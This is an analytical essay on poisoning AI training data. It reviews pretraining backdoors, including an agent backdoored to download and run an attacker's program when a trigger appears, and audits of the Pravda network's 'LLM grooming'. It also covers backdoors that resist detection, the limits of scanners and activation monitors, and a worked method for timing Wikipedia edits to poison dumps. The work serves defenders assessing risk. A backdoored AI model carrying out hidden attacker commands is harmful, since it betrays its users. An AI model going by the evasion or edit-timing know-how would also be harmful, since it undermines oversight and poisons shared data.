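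Later work gives sceptics more support on false beliefs. Graf and colleagues poisoned models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Before post-training, the largest model preferred the attacker's company in 71.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%, shrinking the effect from 19 points to less than 3. The remaining difference may be noise, since the test used three pairs of companies. The effect vanished in the largest model when the planted text had no labels marking it as a question and answer.

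Larger models also kept less of the effect than smaller ones, which would be reassuring if the trend continued. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for an attack with a different aim. The attack was meant to make an agent that works through a computer's command line download and run a program from the attacker's server whenever it met a trigger.

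They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, again with 0.1% poison. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent in three stages: fine-tuning on examples, preference training for safety, and practice on command-line tasks with automatic scoring. One trigger was a rare string of symbols that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's computers.

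The file-path trigger activated the backdoor on 13% of test prompts in the smallest finished agent, 52% in the middle one and 93% in the largest. The rare string activated it on 10.5% of prompts in the largest agent. The agents almost never ran the command without a trigger.

The attack's success depended mostly on how the poison was worded. Earlier researchers had usually written poisoned documents as conversations in which an assistant shows the bad behaviour. Hu and colleagues compared these with ordinary technical prose that stated the link between the trigger and the command as a fact. For the file-path trigger in the largest model, the attack succeeded 3.2% of the time with conversations and 92.7% with prose. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way but contains nothing that would correct false information the model has learned about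 how a computer system works. If so, earlier experiments may have made post-training look more protective than it is, because they tested a weaker kind of poison. This may also help explain why the effect of the question-and-answer texts in Graf and colleagues' test faded, although that test measured a preference rather than an action.

Hu and colleagues reached the 93% figure by counting a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries. An agent that ran it in only 8% of tries on every prompt would score 93%. This may be a fair measure when an attacker needs to succeed only once, but it doesn't mean that the agent nearly always runs the command.

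The attack also took about half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the rare string still worked, but on only 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. They did not test the stronger file-path trigger with fewer documents. They also did not try a larger training set, so it is unclear whether this backdoor needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the data. JoyAI-LLM Flash was trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, and 0.1% of that would be roughly 100 million such documents. If the backdoor needs a fixed share, the sceptics are right that this attack is impractical for almost anyone without a state's resources.

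The next table sets the evidence on rewriting beside the evidence on post-training.

| Planted behaviour | After rewriting by a language model | After post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gibberish when a trigger appears | Almost always removed | Survives, even at 0.001% of the data |
| Repeating private instructions | Almost always removed | Survives |
| Answering harmful requests | Trigger usually removed | No measurable loss of safety |
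| Favouring a company or a false fact | Survives in about two-thirds of pages | Survived in one study, mostly faded in another |
| Running the attacker's command | Not tested | Survives, more strongly in larger models |

The command backdoor is the hardest case for sceptics, because its documents read like normal technical writing. Hu and colleagues argue that this would make them hard to filter out, but they added the documents to already filtered web text, so they didn't test the claim.

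All of these models are small by current standards. The published studies cover either how poisoned content gets into the training data or how it affects the model afterwards, and none covers both using live websites and a released product. Sceptics can fairly say that nobody has shown a complete attack, but not that post-training reliably cleans up a poisoned model.

### The Pravda network

The main dispute about a real campaign is about the pro-Russian Pravda network. About 150 sites in the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of the sites.

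The American Sunlight Project, a research group, concluded in February 2025 that the network appeared to be aimed more at chatbots than at people, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports. The group called this tactic "LLM grooming". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, its researchers described only a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat the propaganda.

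In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. It reported that the chatbots repeated them in 33% of answers. Newspapers and policy writers have widely cited this figure as proof that grooming works.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, repeating each question four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda site to support a falsehood. In most of the other answers that referred to one, the chatbot said that the claims were unverified or linked them to disinformation, although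 about a third presented the site as one side of a set of conflicting reports.

How often the chatbots cited Pravda sites depended heavily on the question. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned well-known falsehoods that reputable outlets had debunked, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, for example about biological laboratories in Armenia. Of the 34 references to Pravda sites, 14 came from NewsGuard's questions, 20 from the obscure ones and none from the well-known falsehoods. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite the network mainly when they are asked about a data void, a subject with few reliable pages. They see these citations as a sign of a gap in the available information, not of successful manipulation.

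They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for wording some to get around safety filters, and for counting answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The last point alone could account for a large part of the gap. They acknowledge that their own study is also small. Repeating 13 questions 32 times gives a good idea of how chatbots answer those questions, but is much weaker evidence of how they answer the thousands of others that someone might ask.

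Later audits have mostly given figures between 24% and 35%, but they count different things:

| Audit | Questions | Chatbots | What counts as a failure | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 Pravda stories | 10 | Repeating a false claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions on Kremlin claims | 4 | Supporting a false claim | 5% |
| NewsGuard, May 2025 | Pravda claims | 10 | Repeating a false claim or not responding | 24% |
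| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims in the news | 10 | Repeating a false claim | 35% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 10 false claims in the news | 11 | Repeating a false claim | Over 28% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 30 questions on Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims | 6 | Anything short of a clear debunking | About 25% |

The August 2025 figure was nearly double the 18% recorded a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that in 2024 most chatbots declined to answer questions about news and politics. A chatbot that refuses can't repeat a falsehood, so part of the increase came from chatbots answering more often. Refusals can also raise a failure rate. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) found that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk 53% of pro-China claims, against 24% for Western ones, mainly because the Chinese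 chatbots often declined to respond.

The choice of chatbots also matters. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, Inflection's chatbot gave false information in 57% of its answers and Perplexity in 47%, but Alyukov and colleagues tested neither. Both studies tested Gemini, and NewsGuard found a rate of 17% while Alyukov and colleagues found 13.5%. The questions and dates differed, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the two sets of results are closer than the headline figures suggest.

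NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares chatbots with ordinary web search. For each of 15 false stories, NPR and NewsGuard asked one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The six chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time, and they left a falsehood unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links below them. Google objected that such questions are rare. That is probably true, and it supports the sceptics, because the rates describe people who ask about a falsehood, not chatbot users in general.

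### Why grooming and data voids can both be real

Alyukov and colleagues treat grooming and data voids as competing explanations. They reason that if grooming had worked, references to Pravda sites would have appeared for all kinds of questions, not just obscure ones. But the two explanations are compatible. A successful grooming campaign could put false pages online that surface mainly in data voids, which would produce the pattern they found. Search engines usually rank reliable pages above a little-read propaganda site, so a planted page is more likely to surface when nobody else has written about the subject, as with the hot-dog contest that a BBC journalist invented.

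Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states target such gaps. Alyukov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they doubt it describes Pravda, because the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. That is evidence against careful targeting, but a network that publishes millions of articles will still fill many gaps without targeting them.

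The practical disagreement is therefore about scale. Alyukov and colleagues argue that the propaganda does harm only if a user asks a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards then fail. They add that Russian propagandists exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, so alarmed reports may help them.

The argument that true pages outnumber false ones is weaker in some languages than in others. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (2026), Lin and Blachez report that chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English, and attribute the difference to the sources available in each language. NPR describes a study in *Nature* that found chatbots more positive about China's government when people asked in Chinese, with a similar pattern for other countries that have little media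 freedom. A state that controls most of what people publish in a language can influence the training data without planting anything covertly.

None of the audits separates what a chatbot learned in training from what it found by searching, and many of the failures seem to come from searching. After Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025, it began citing the Pravda network's posts on VK, a Russian social media site, according to The Decoder. The sceptics are right that the Pravda network's effect on trained models remains unproven.

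### Attackers who announce themselves

Some opponents of AI now try to poison models openly. The Register, a technology news site, reported in January 2026 on Poison Fountain, a campaign that asks website owners to feed AI crawlers code containing subtle errors. The report did not identify any model the campaign had damaged. A visit from a crawler would show only that the code had reached the first of the sceptics' four steps.

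The method also has weaknesses that a secret attacker could avoid. Faulty code without a rare trigger has to compete with all the sound code in the training data. Because the campaign is public, developers can also download its material and use it to build a filter. If such a campaign achieves little, that is evidence that crude public attacks are weak, but it is not much evidence about an attacker who secretly plants a narrow backdoor.

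### How much a clean search proves

The lack of documented attacks is reassuring only if someone has looked for them in the right places. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of earlier split-view poisoning by searching for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now served different images.

The original files of the image dataset CC-3M were available for comparison. Among domains with more than ten images, one matched the pattern, and it belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. A stricter comparison, which flagged any change to a file, found two more domains. Both owners had let the registration record lapse and had re-encoded the images. The search was fairly thorough for one method in one dataset, although it left out the smallest domains.

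The search of LAION-400M was much less thorough. Carlini and colleagues had only numerical summaries of what the original images showed. By August 2022, 183 million images had changed, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one of them. The researchers examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

A rough calculation shows that this check rules out little. If an attacker had bought 20 of the changed domains, a random sample of 3,000 would have had about a 1.4% chance of including at least one of them. Checking the 700 domains with the most changes improves the odds of catching an attacker who bought large sites, but not one who bought small ones.

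If d is the chance that a search would have found an attack that really happened, then finding nothing changes the odds of an attack as follows:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (1 − d)

Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that an attacker had poisoned LAION-400M in this way should lower that estimate to 19.8% if d, the chance that the search would have caught such an attack, is 1.4%. If d is 90%, they should lower it to about 2.4%. The CC-3M search may come close to a 90% detection rate for domains with more than ten images.

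Both searches covered only images on domains that had changed hands, so they could not have found a planted comment, a page that someone altered in transit, or a false page on a site the attacker had always owned. For text, which matters most for chatbots, a search would also have to recognise a false sentence among trillions of words without a trusted original for comparison.

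## Whether more damaging attacks are easier to detect

An attack that reaches many people, or hurts a few badly, gives people more reason to look for the cause. If this is generally true, it limits the damage from poisoned web data, because the worst attacks would end soonest and an attacker could rarely have an effect that is both large and lasting.

Computer viruses have sometimes followed this pattern. In *The Subversive Trilemma*, a study of hacking by states, Maschmeyer (2021) argues that the more systems an operation affects, the more likely it is that one of the victims will discover it. His example is Stuxnet, a virus that sabotaged Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges. It spread far beyond the enrichment plant, apparently by accident, and in 2010 an antivirus company in Belarus found it on computers outside the plant.

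Poisoned web data differs from a virus in where people can find it, and more harm doesn't make it easier to find everywhere.

### Four places to notice an attack

Someone could notice tampering in the data, on the network, in the model or in the model's outputs:

| Place | Who could notice | What makes an attack easier to notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Developers and curators who filter or audit it | Many planted documents, or strange ones |
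| Network | Crawler operators, site owners and other networks | Many altered replies, false routes or false certificates |
| Model | Developers and auditors who test it or study its weights | Behaviour that appears often in tests, or leaves a strong trace in the weights |
| Outputs | Users, and whoever handles their complaints | Many affected answers, and harm that people can trace to them |

The harm itself makes detection more likely only in the model's outputs. Suppose a developer audits a million random documents from a collection of 10 billion that includes 250 poisoned ones. The chance of drawing at least one poisoned document is about 2.5%, whether those documents teach the model to write gibberish or to run an attacker's program.

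The auditor must also recognise a poisoned document, and Banerjee and Aarne cite two recent attacks that make this harder. In Phantom Transfer, a language model judge failed to filter out the poisoned samples even when told exactly how the attack worked. In Inductive Backdoors, neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appears in the training data, because the model generalises to both from other examples. Banerjee and Aarne discuss these as attacks on post-training data, which outsiders can rarely access.

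A forged reply also leaves the same evidence in a recording of network traffic whether the altered page is about restaurants or reactor safety.

### How much harm comes before detection

A simple model of the outputs illustrates how reach and severity affect the total harm, but it is not an estimate. Each answer that the attack affects is one exposure. Each exposure does harm h, and somebody notices the tampering with probability q. The attack stops as soon as somebody notices.

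The number of exposures then works like the number of times a player must roll a die to get a six. A six has a probability of 1/6, and it takes six rolls on average. Here it takes 1/q exposures on average, so

expected harm = h / q

The formula doesn't include reach, so broad and narrow attacks have the same expected number of exposures, though a broad attack accumulates them faster. The table assumes that q is 1/1,000 and adds a case in which the defender takes a day to respond.

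| Exposures a day | Average time until someone notices | Total exposures if the attack stops at once | Total exposures if stopping it takes a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 days | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| 10,000 | 2.4 hours | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 86 seconds | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

With r exposures a day and a response delay of D days, the expected harm is h × (1/q + rD). The delay adds little to the harm from a narrow attack but can account for almost all the harm from a broad one. An attacker who expects a slow response therefore does better with a short, broad attack, even though people notice it sooner.

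Noticing an attack doesn't always lead to a response. In December 2015, hackers cut the power to 230,000 people in western Ukraine. According to Maschmeyer, all the electricity companies involved had found the intrusion months earlier, but none reported it or acted on it.

A more severe attack raises the harm to each victim, h, but it also raises the chance that a victim traces the cause, q, because people investigate large losses more carefully. Suppose a chatbot gives out a scammer's support number, each caller loses $10, and one caller in 1,000 works out where the false number came from. The expected loss before someone traces the cause is $10,000. If each caller loses $1,000 instead and one in ten traces the cause, the expected loss is still $10,000. The supposed rule that more damaging attacks are easier to detect therefore limits the total harm only if q rises at least in proportion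 to h.

More damaging attacks may be easier to detect when they involve fraud, but this is less likely when they put flaws in computer code. A bank that loses money to hackers will notice the loss and may find the flaw they used. It may then blame an ordinary programming mistake and never suspect that someone poisoned the coding model. Because q is the chance of noticing the tampering, noticing only the loss doesn't count as detection.

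### When exposures are not independent

The model assumes that every exposure has the same, independent chance of detection, q. In practice, detection often depends on the falsehood itself, which is the same in every exposure. Suppose an attacker thinks a planted claim is equally likely to be obvious, with a q of 1/100, or subtle, with a q of 1/100,000. The expected number of exposures before detection is about 50,000, because half of such attacks last about 100 exposures and the other half last about 100,000. Calculating from the average q, about 1/200, would give only 200. A few subtle attacks can therefore do most of the harm, even if people catch the typical attack quickly.

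Repeated use has a similar effect, because a programmer who misses the first flaw in a coding agent's work will probably miss the twentieth. If each person uses the system 20 times but has only one real chance to notice, the expected number of exposures rises from 1,000 to 20,000.

When a company waits for several complaints before acting, a broad attack can affect fewer answers than a narrow one before it is stopped. A company may dismiss a single complaint, as OpenAI did when it closed a report of false support numbers as "not reproducible". Suppose it acts only after five complaints within a day, and one exposure in 1,000 leads to a complaint. An attack with 10,000 exposures a day produces ten complaints a day, so the company acts after about half a day and 5,000 exposures. An attack with ten exposures a day produces about one complaint every 100 days, so it would almost never reach the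 threshold. After ten years, it would have affected 36,500 answers.

Under this rule, the narrow attack eventually does more harm than the broad one, so the supposed trade-off between damage and stealth holds only in a limited form. Defenders who look for patterns notice broad attacks more easily, and a narrow attack can continue for years because no pattern emerges.

### Degraded models, biased models and backdoors

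Attacks that aim to make a model worse overall are the easiest to detect. Developers compare each new model with earlier ones on benchmarks, so they can see a serious loss of ability before release. Banerjee and Aarne note that developers also save copies of a model throughout training and record how well each predicts text. If someone tampered with the weights directly, the prediction error would jump from one copy to the next.

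A broad political bias is also fairly easy to find. If it appears in one political answer in ten, an evaluator who asks 100 political questions will almost certainly see it. The evaluator may have more trouble persuading others that it is a bias, because people disagree about what a neutral answer looks like. Banerjee and Aarne note that it is hard to trace a bias to particular documents among trillions of tokens, or to remove it without making the model less capable.

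Neither kind of test is likely to find a backdoor with a narrow trigger. If the trigger is a natural situation that occurs in one prompt in a million, a test with 100,000 ordinary prompts has about a 10% chance of including it. The evaluator must then recognise that the answer is more than an ordinary mistake. If the trigger is a long random string, the chance of including it is practically zero.

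Backdoors are the main exception to the claim that more damaging attacks are easier to detect. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone that works normally until its camera sees a particular marking, and then fails to engage the target. The attacker might need only one activation, in which case a defender who discovers the backdoor through its effects would be too late.

An attacker still has to prevent accidental activation, and even a carefully chosen trigger may be less exact than intended. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted triggers also set off several backdoors. But in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), phrases such as "you are now deployed" did not set off a backdoor whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. So the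 rate of accidental activation seems to depend on how the attacker made the backdoor. According to *Lethe* (2025), requiring several triggers at once, an option in Banerjee and Aarne's fictional case, makes accidental activation much rarer.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors that avoid ordinary tests also can't be found by any efficient search. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly adds a backdoor and sells applicants a way to get any loan approved by changing a few digits of the amount they request.

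The first construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a check to the classifier that looks for a valid signature hidden in the application's digits. If there is one, the classifier gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise it works as before. A tester who lacks the key and can only submit applications can't find one on which the altered classifier differs from the original, because that would require forging a signature. However, someone who can read the classifier's code might see the added check.

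The second construction stays hidden even from a tester who sees all the weights and the training data. It works for simpler models that start with randomly chosen features. The company runs the normal training method on the normal data but replaces the random numbers with others that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Telling the two sets of numbers apart would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues found a similar method for networks with one hidden layer.

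*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended this kind of result to a large class of deeper networks. The altered and unaltered models are so close statistically that a tester with all the weights and unlimited computing power couldn't reliably tell them apart.

Both papers assume that the attacker trains the model. Someone who plants web pages controls neither the developer's code nor its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues say that data-poisoning strategies "likely fail to be undetectable". They base this on experiments in which earlier researchers found statistical traces of poisoned examples, and they do not prove it. The theorems are therefore more relevant to an intruder or a dishonest supplier than to someone who poisons the open web.

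Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that this difference is fundamental. He considers an attacker who has a secret rule for deciding which inputs are triggers and can affect the model only by labelling training examples according to that rule. If the finished model responds correctly to new triggers, the training process must have learned the rule from the examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same process and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the model can't learn it either, so the attack fails.

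Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers to learn from, the attacker's models classified 86–94% of new lists correctly and the defender's 85–93%. Under a hard rule, whether a list was a trigger depended on the remainder after multiplying each number by a secret weight, adding the results and dividing by 1,024. Both sides' models then did no better than chance on new lists, although the attacker's had memorised most of their training examples.

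The argument gives the defender a representative set of triggers, which may be very hard to get. Kaneko says an attacker can make this harder by using rare triggers. The proof also assumes that the poisoned examples resemble the inputs that later set off the backdoor, but planted web pages may not. Hu and colleagues, for example, used technical prose that described a trigger as a fact about a computer system. Kaneko removes one reason to think poisoned backdoors are impossible to uncover, but doesn't offer a way to find one when the defender has no examples.

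### Finding backdoors in practice

Practical searches for backdoors have improved. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had backdoors producing a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 20%.

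The scanner did less well when the output varied. Six models had a backdoor that inserted insecure code, as in Banerjee and Aarne's fictional case, and the scanner recovered a working trigger for most of them. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest commercial models.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for triggers without running the suspect model. The method compares a fine-tuned model with the original model and with at least five harmless fine-tuned versions of it. It then ranks every token in the vocabulary by how unusually the changed weights respond to it. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

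Khilar then designed attacks against the method. When he trained models to score low on his own test, the method identified the trigger in none of them, though the backdoor still worked every time. This attack requires control over training, which someone who plants web pages doesn't have. But the method also needs a trustworthy original model for comparison, and if the poison was in the pre-training data, the original contains the backdoor too.

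*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer research programme, funded from 2020 by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, that reached more pessimistic conclusions. Methods that examine a model's weights worked much less well on large models than on small ones. Working backwards from the model to a trigger was arguably the most successful approach, but it took a lot of computing power. Models also developed weaknesses without being attacked, such as associating cows with grass, which makes it harder to tell a flawed model from a sabotaged one. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection infeasible for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea.

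A backdoor that is rarely active is harder to find, both with ordinary tests and by searching for it directly. Khilar reviews three theoretical accounts, which agree that a backdoor is easier to detect the more often the model's behaviour departs from normal. The factors he lists don't include how much harm each departure does.

Defenders may be able to detect a backdoor more easily when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites an experiment in which simple classifiers used a model's internal activity to detect when it was about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on a measure of how reliably they ranked such cases above normal ones, even when the researchers had trained them without knowing the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also found internal patterns that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, but the researchers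 knew the triggers. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy from outputs alone, but on a single backdoored model.

Monitors like these could raise q for the exposures that matter, but normal uses can far outnumber real activations. If a trigger appears once in a million uses and the monitor wrongly flags one normal use in 1,000, there will be about 1,000 false alarms for each real activation. That many checks may be worthwhile when an agent is about to move money or run a program, but probably not when a chatbot is answering everyday questions.

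### The subversive trilemma

Maschmeyer argues that state hackers must trade off speed, intensity and control, a problem he calls the subversive trilemma. Speed is how soon an operation has an effect. Intensity combines the severity of the effect on each target with the number of targets. Control is how far the hackers can direct the system they have entered and the effects they cause through it. Improving one of the three usually worsens the others. For instance, haste leads to mistakes, and entering more systems gives more victims a chance to discover the intrusion.

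He tested it on five operations against Ukraine that researchers attribute to hackers with Russian state backing:

| Operation | Preparation | Scale | Discovered early? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Low | No | Systems down for up to 20 hours; election unaffected |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | High | Yes | Power cut for 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | High | Yes | Power cut for 75 minutes |
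| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Highest | Yes | Measurable damage to Ukraine's economy, and unintended damage elsewhere |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Low | No | Limited disruption that stayed under control |

The pattern fits the claim about reach, since all three large operations were discovered early and neither of the small ones was. But five operations in one conflict are a small sample, and Maschmeyer attributes four of them to the same group. All three large operations also had some effect despite being discovered early.

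Poisoning training data shares two of these difficulties, since it is slow and gives the attacker little control over which pages a developer keeps or who else trains on them. A state that poisoned public code might introduce the same flaws into its own companies' software, much as NotPetya caused damage its makers had not intended.

A virus becomes easier to discover as it spreads, but this is less true of a backdoor trained into a language model. Each computer that a virus infects is another place where someone might find it, whereas a developer can serve the same model weights to any number of people. Extra users give the defender nothing new to notice while the backdoor is inactive, so the attacker can reach more people at little extra risk until the backdoor activates.

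Discovery may also do less to end an attack that has poisoned a model. Maschmeyer says discovery usually means failure, because victims can delete a virus and repair the weakness it used. A search company can also drop a poisoned page from its index. But Reese and colleagues say defenders can't be certain they have completely removed a backdoor from a poisoned model. A developer can withdraw its model, but if the weights are open, it can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. These limits make the delay D much longer in the simple model.

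Some campaigns don't rely on secrecy. Researchers have publicly identified the Pravda network and traced its links, but its articles remain online. *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (Maschmeyer, 2022) limits its claim to operations that depend on secret exploitation, so the claim largely doesn't cover a network that publishes propaganda openly. The paper replies to *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (Healey, 2022), which argues that Maschmeyer underestimated how useful cyber operations can be. Even if Healey is right, that wouldn't refute the narrower point that wider access gives more people a chance to discover an intrusion.

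### Choosing fewer victims

An attacker can lower the risk of detection by affecting fewer people. This limits the harm only if the attacker needs many victims. Suppose one attack does 1 unit of harm to each of 50,000 people and another does 1,000 units to each of 50, so the total harm is the same. If each victim has a 1/1,000 chance of noticing the attack, somebody will almost certainly notice the broad one before it finishes, but the narrow one has only about a 5% chance of detection. If the greater harm leads people to investigate and raises each victim's chance of noticing to 1/50, the narrow attack's chance of detection rises to about 64%. A narrow, severe attack is therefore safest for the attacker when its victims can't easily connect the harm to the model.

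Selective targeting can make a victim's complaint harder to confirm. If a poisoned coding model adds flaws only to one company's code, people who test the model on other code won't see them. Cloaking causes the same problem for retrieval, because a website can show malicious content to the targeted AI system and a harmless page to anyone else who checks.

Attacking fewer targets has disadvantages for the attacker. A trigger that depends on a particular company's file names is useless if the company renames the files or chooses another model. The choice of victims can also suggest who is responsible. If investigators found that a model wrote faulty code only for American defence contractors, they would have only a few likely suspects.

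This matters more to a state than to a hobbyist. Banerjee and Aarne list diplomatic costs, sanctions and retaliation among the risks a state faces if its victims identify it. Maschmeyer separates two kinds of secrecy that can protect it. An operation is clandestine if nobody knows it is happening, and covert if people may know about it but not who is behind it. A state gains on balance only if

expected benefit > P(noticed) × P(identified once noticed) × cost of being identified

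An attacker who plants pages on the open web can be hard to identify even after someone finds the pages, because anyone could have written them. Interception leaves fewer suspects, because few organisations have equipment in the right place on the network. A state may therefore prefer to plant data even when it could intercept traffic, although planting gives it less control over who receives the data.

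The consequences of being identified don't deter every state. In October 2014, the security company iSight publicly linked a group of hackers to a Russian espionage campaign. The same group went on to attack Ukraine's power grid, cutting off power in December 2015 and again a year later. Russia has never acknowledged any of the five operations.

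## How timing and opportunity limit the attacker

An attacker's altered data must be in place when the AI system collects it. The period in which this is possible, called the attack window, can last for years with some methods of attack and only a few minutes with others. After collection, the attacker may wait months for any effect, and in that time the developer may change its filters or replace the model.

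### Frontrunning a Wikipedia snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site, so developers download its periodic snapshots, called dumps. Editors undo most vandalism long before the next dump, so an attacker who uses frontrunning poisoning has to predict when the program that creates the dump will copy the article, and edit it just before then.

Wikipedia is worth an attacker's effort because AI developers rely on it heavily. Carlini and colleagues note that English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model from Google. Google trained BERT's multilingual version entirely on Wikipedia, in 104 languages.

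When the researchers studied the dumps in 2022, the copying times were easy to predict. English Wikipedia's dumps started on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs ran at once, and each worked through its own block of articles in order of their ID numbers. The whole job took nearly a day, so the programs might copy one article in the morning and another that evening. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published live progress reports, so anyone could see when a dump had started. The programs also kept almost the same pace from one dump to the next. An article that they had reached nine hours into the last dump would come up about nine hours into the next:

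t_i ≈ t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev)

Here t_i is when a program copies article i, t_0 is when the dump starts, and "prev" marks the same times for the previous dump.

The dumps didn't record when a program copied each article, so the researchers worked this out from the edit records. The program copied an article after the last edit that appears in the dump and before the first edit that doesn't. Those two edits may be days apart, but each program copied the articles in its block in order, so edits to other articles in the block narrow the range. If the dump includes an edit made to one article at 14:10, the program must have copied every later article in that block after 14:10.

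### One article's timeline

Suppose English Wikipedia has an article about the volunteer's software library. The dump of 1 June starts at 08:00, and the attacker estimates from the edit records that a program copied the article at 17:40, which is 9 hours and 40 minutes later. The next dump starts at 08:00 on 20 June, so the formula again predicts 17:40. But the dumps tended to get slightly faster, and this time the program reaches the article at 17:20. The result depends on when the attacker adds a false installation step and when another editor removes it:

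| Attacker's edit | Editor's repair | Article in the snapshot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17:30 | 17:35 | Sound, because the attacker edited after the copy |
| 16:50 | 16:55 | Sound, because the repair came before the copy |
| 16:50 | 17:25 | Contains the false step |

In the last case, Wikipedia's readers could see the false step for only 35 minutes, but the step stays in that snapshot and in any dataset built from it. Developers who wait for the 1 July dump will get the repaired article.

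Carlini and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if nobody had reverted it before the copy and the attacker had not made it after the copy. Averaged over n articles, this gives

success rate = (1/n) × Σ (1 − r_i) × (1 − l_i)

where r_i is the probability that an editor reverts the change to article i before the copy, and l_i is 1 if the attacker edits too late and 0 otherwise. In the example, an edit at 16:50 has to survive for 30 minutes. About 35% of the reversions in the study took longer than that, so the edit has roughly a 35% chance. An edit at 17:30 has none. An attacker therefore has to edit late enough to beat the editors but early enough not to miss the copy. The researchers tried many different offsets from the predicted time and used the one with the best average result.

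### What the attack could have achieved in 2022

The researchers estimated when the previous dump had copied each article, with an average error of at most 27 minutes. Their forecasts for the next dump were usually within about 30 minutes. They added these errors together and assumed that an attacker could edit an article within an hour of the copy.

One study measured how quickly editors revert changes by searching the comments on all English Wikipedia edits from January 2021 to June 2022 for words such as "revert". Half of the reversions it found came within about five minutes, but 32% took more than an hour. Obvious vandalism may disappear faster than this, and the figures leave out edits that nobody noticed.

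The researchers estimated from this that an attacker could have poisoned at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a single dump. This is much lower than 32%, partly because they knew only a range of possible copying times for each article. They cautiously required the edit to come before the earliest of these times and survive until the latest.

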